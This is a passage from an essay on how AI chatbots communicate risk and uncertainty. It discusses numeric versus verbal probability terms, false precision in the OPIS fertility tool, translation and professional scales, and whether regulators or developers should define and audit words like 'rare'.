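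"Anyone who can see these photos can copy them and use AI tools to turn them into convincing fakes. I don't know of a reliable count of how often that happens to families who share albums like yours, so I can't call the risk high or low. You could limit the album to people you know and leave out photos that show the school's name. I'd check again who has access when the school year starts."

Without a count, the chatbot would have no basis for calling the harm "unlikely" either. The mother can still make a sensible decision, because limiting the album has little downside for her and would be worthwhile across a wide range of likelihoods.

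### False precision and unread numbers

A number can make an estimate look more exact than it is. In an example from Sivaprasad and Reiter, OPIS puts a couple's chance of a baby after one cycle of treatment at 35.04%, then restates this as approximately 35 couples in 100. The extra 0.04% amounts to four couples in 10,000, and a tool with no input for smoking can't be that accurate. "About 35 in 100" is enough, and "between 30 and 40 in 100" would be better if that is what the data support.

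Undated design guidance from Microsoft recommends matching the precision of the words to the precision of the system, for example by choosing between "will" and "might". Microsoft suggests this approach for low stakes and for cases where users don't want precise figures or none exist. It also warns that uncertain language can become so ambiguous that it means nothing. The approach therefore suits film recommendations better than information about medicines.

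Other critics worry that people won't read or understand the numbers. Of 37 patients who gave feedback on OPIS, about nine (24%) said they didn't understand what their results meant. That is a serious failure, but it isn't clear that the number caused it. OPIS also shows a graph of the cumulative chance over six cycles, which is harder to follow than a count of couples. Most readers ignore definitions behind a link, so the number has to be in the sentence itself, and a count in a short sentence is about the easiest way to read a risk.

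Some people also don't want to know their odds. Anthropic gives the example of a patient who wants to talk through a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. A chatbot can ask before it gives a prognosis, but if someone describes the signs of a stroke, it should tell them the risk without asking first.

### Other languages and other professions

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that people in different fields and cultures interpret the same phrases differently. A single table of words will therefore not mean the same thing to every reader, and a translated vocabulary needs its own test with readers of each language. The bands can stay the same across languages even if the words differ. "3 in 100" is also much easier to translate accurately than "unlikely", so including the number protects the reader if a translator picks a poor word.

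This would also fit OpenAI's view that style should vary with language and culture. A chatbot can be brisk with one user and gentle with another, as long as it gives both the same figure.

Professional scales need a different solution because no single list can match them all. A 3% likelihood is "almost no chance" to an intelligence analyst and "common" on a medicine leaflet. A chatbot could give the number by default and use a profession's term only when the user has a document that contains it, naming the scale as in the reply about nausea. The program that chooses the term would then need to record which document the user is reading. Until every leaflet changed, a new universal scale, though tidier, would give patients one more conflicting definition.

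### Who would set and check the standard?

Defining "rare" and estimating how often a side effect occurs are separate jobs, and different bodies could do them. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow the evidence even when that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, so Claude could accept a regulator's definition of "rare" as 0.01% to 0.1% and still dispute that a particular side effect is rare. If the leaflet relied on a figure of 0.05% and later trials found 0.5%, a good reply would give both figures and their sources. The auditor would have to decide in advance which figure to use, or a developer could always claim that its model had better evidence.

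Developers could set the definitions themselves, and one company could borrow another's, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their documents in the public domain. But they revise these documents often. OpenAI's October 2026 version came about ten weeks after the previous one, according to Infobae. If the band for "unlikely" changed with each version, an auditor couldn't combine counts from before and after a change. Developers also have reasons to prefer definitions that make their own products look safe or protect them from blame.

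Drug regulators are a better choice for medicine. They already publish bands, and official frequencies exist for many side effects, so an auditor could begin with the 500-question test without access to anyone's conversations. Some of the questions would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. The share of warnings that avoid the defined terms is harder to measure from outside, because the auditor would need a sample of real replies with users' personal details removed.

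Some outside check is necessary even if every developer adopts the same list. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their documents describe, so a published definition of "rare" would show only what a company intends the word to mean.
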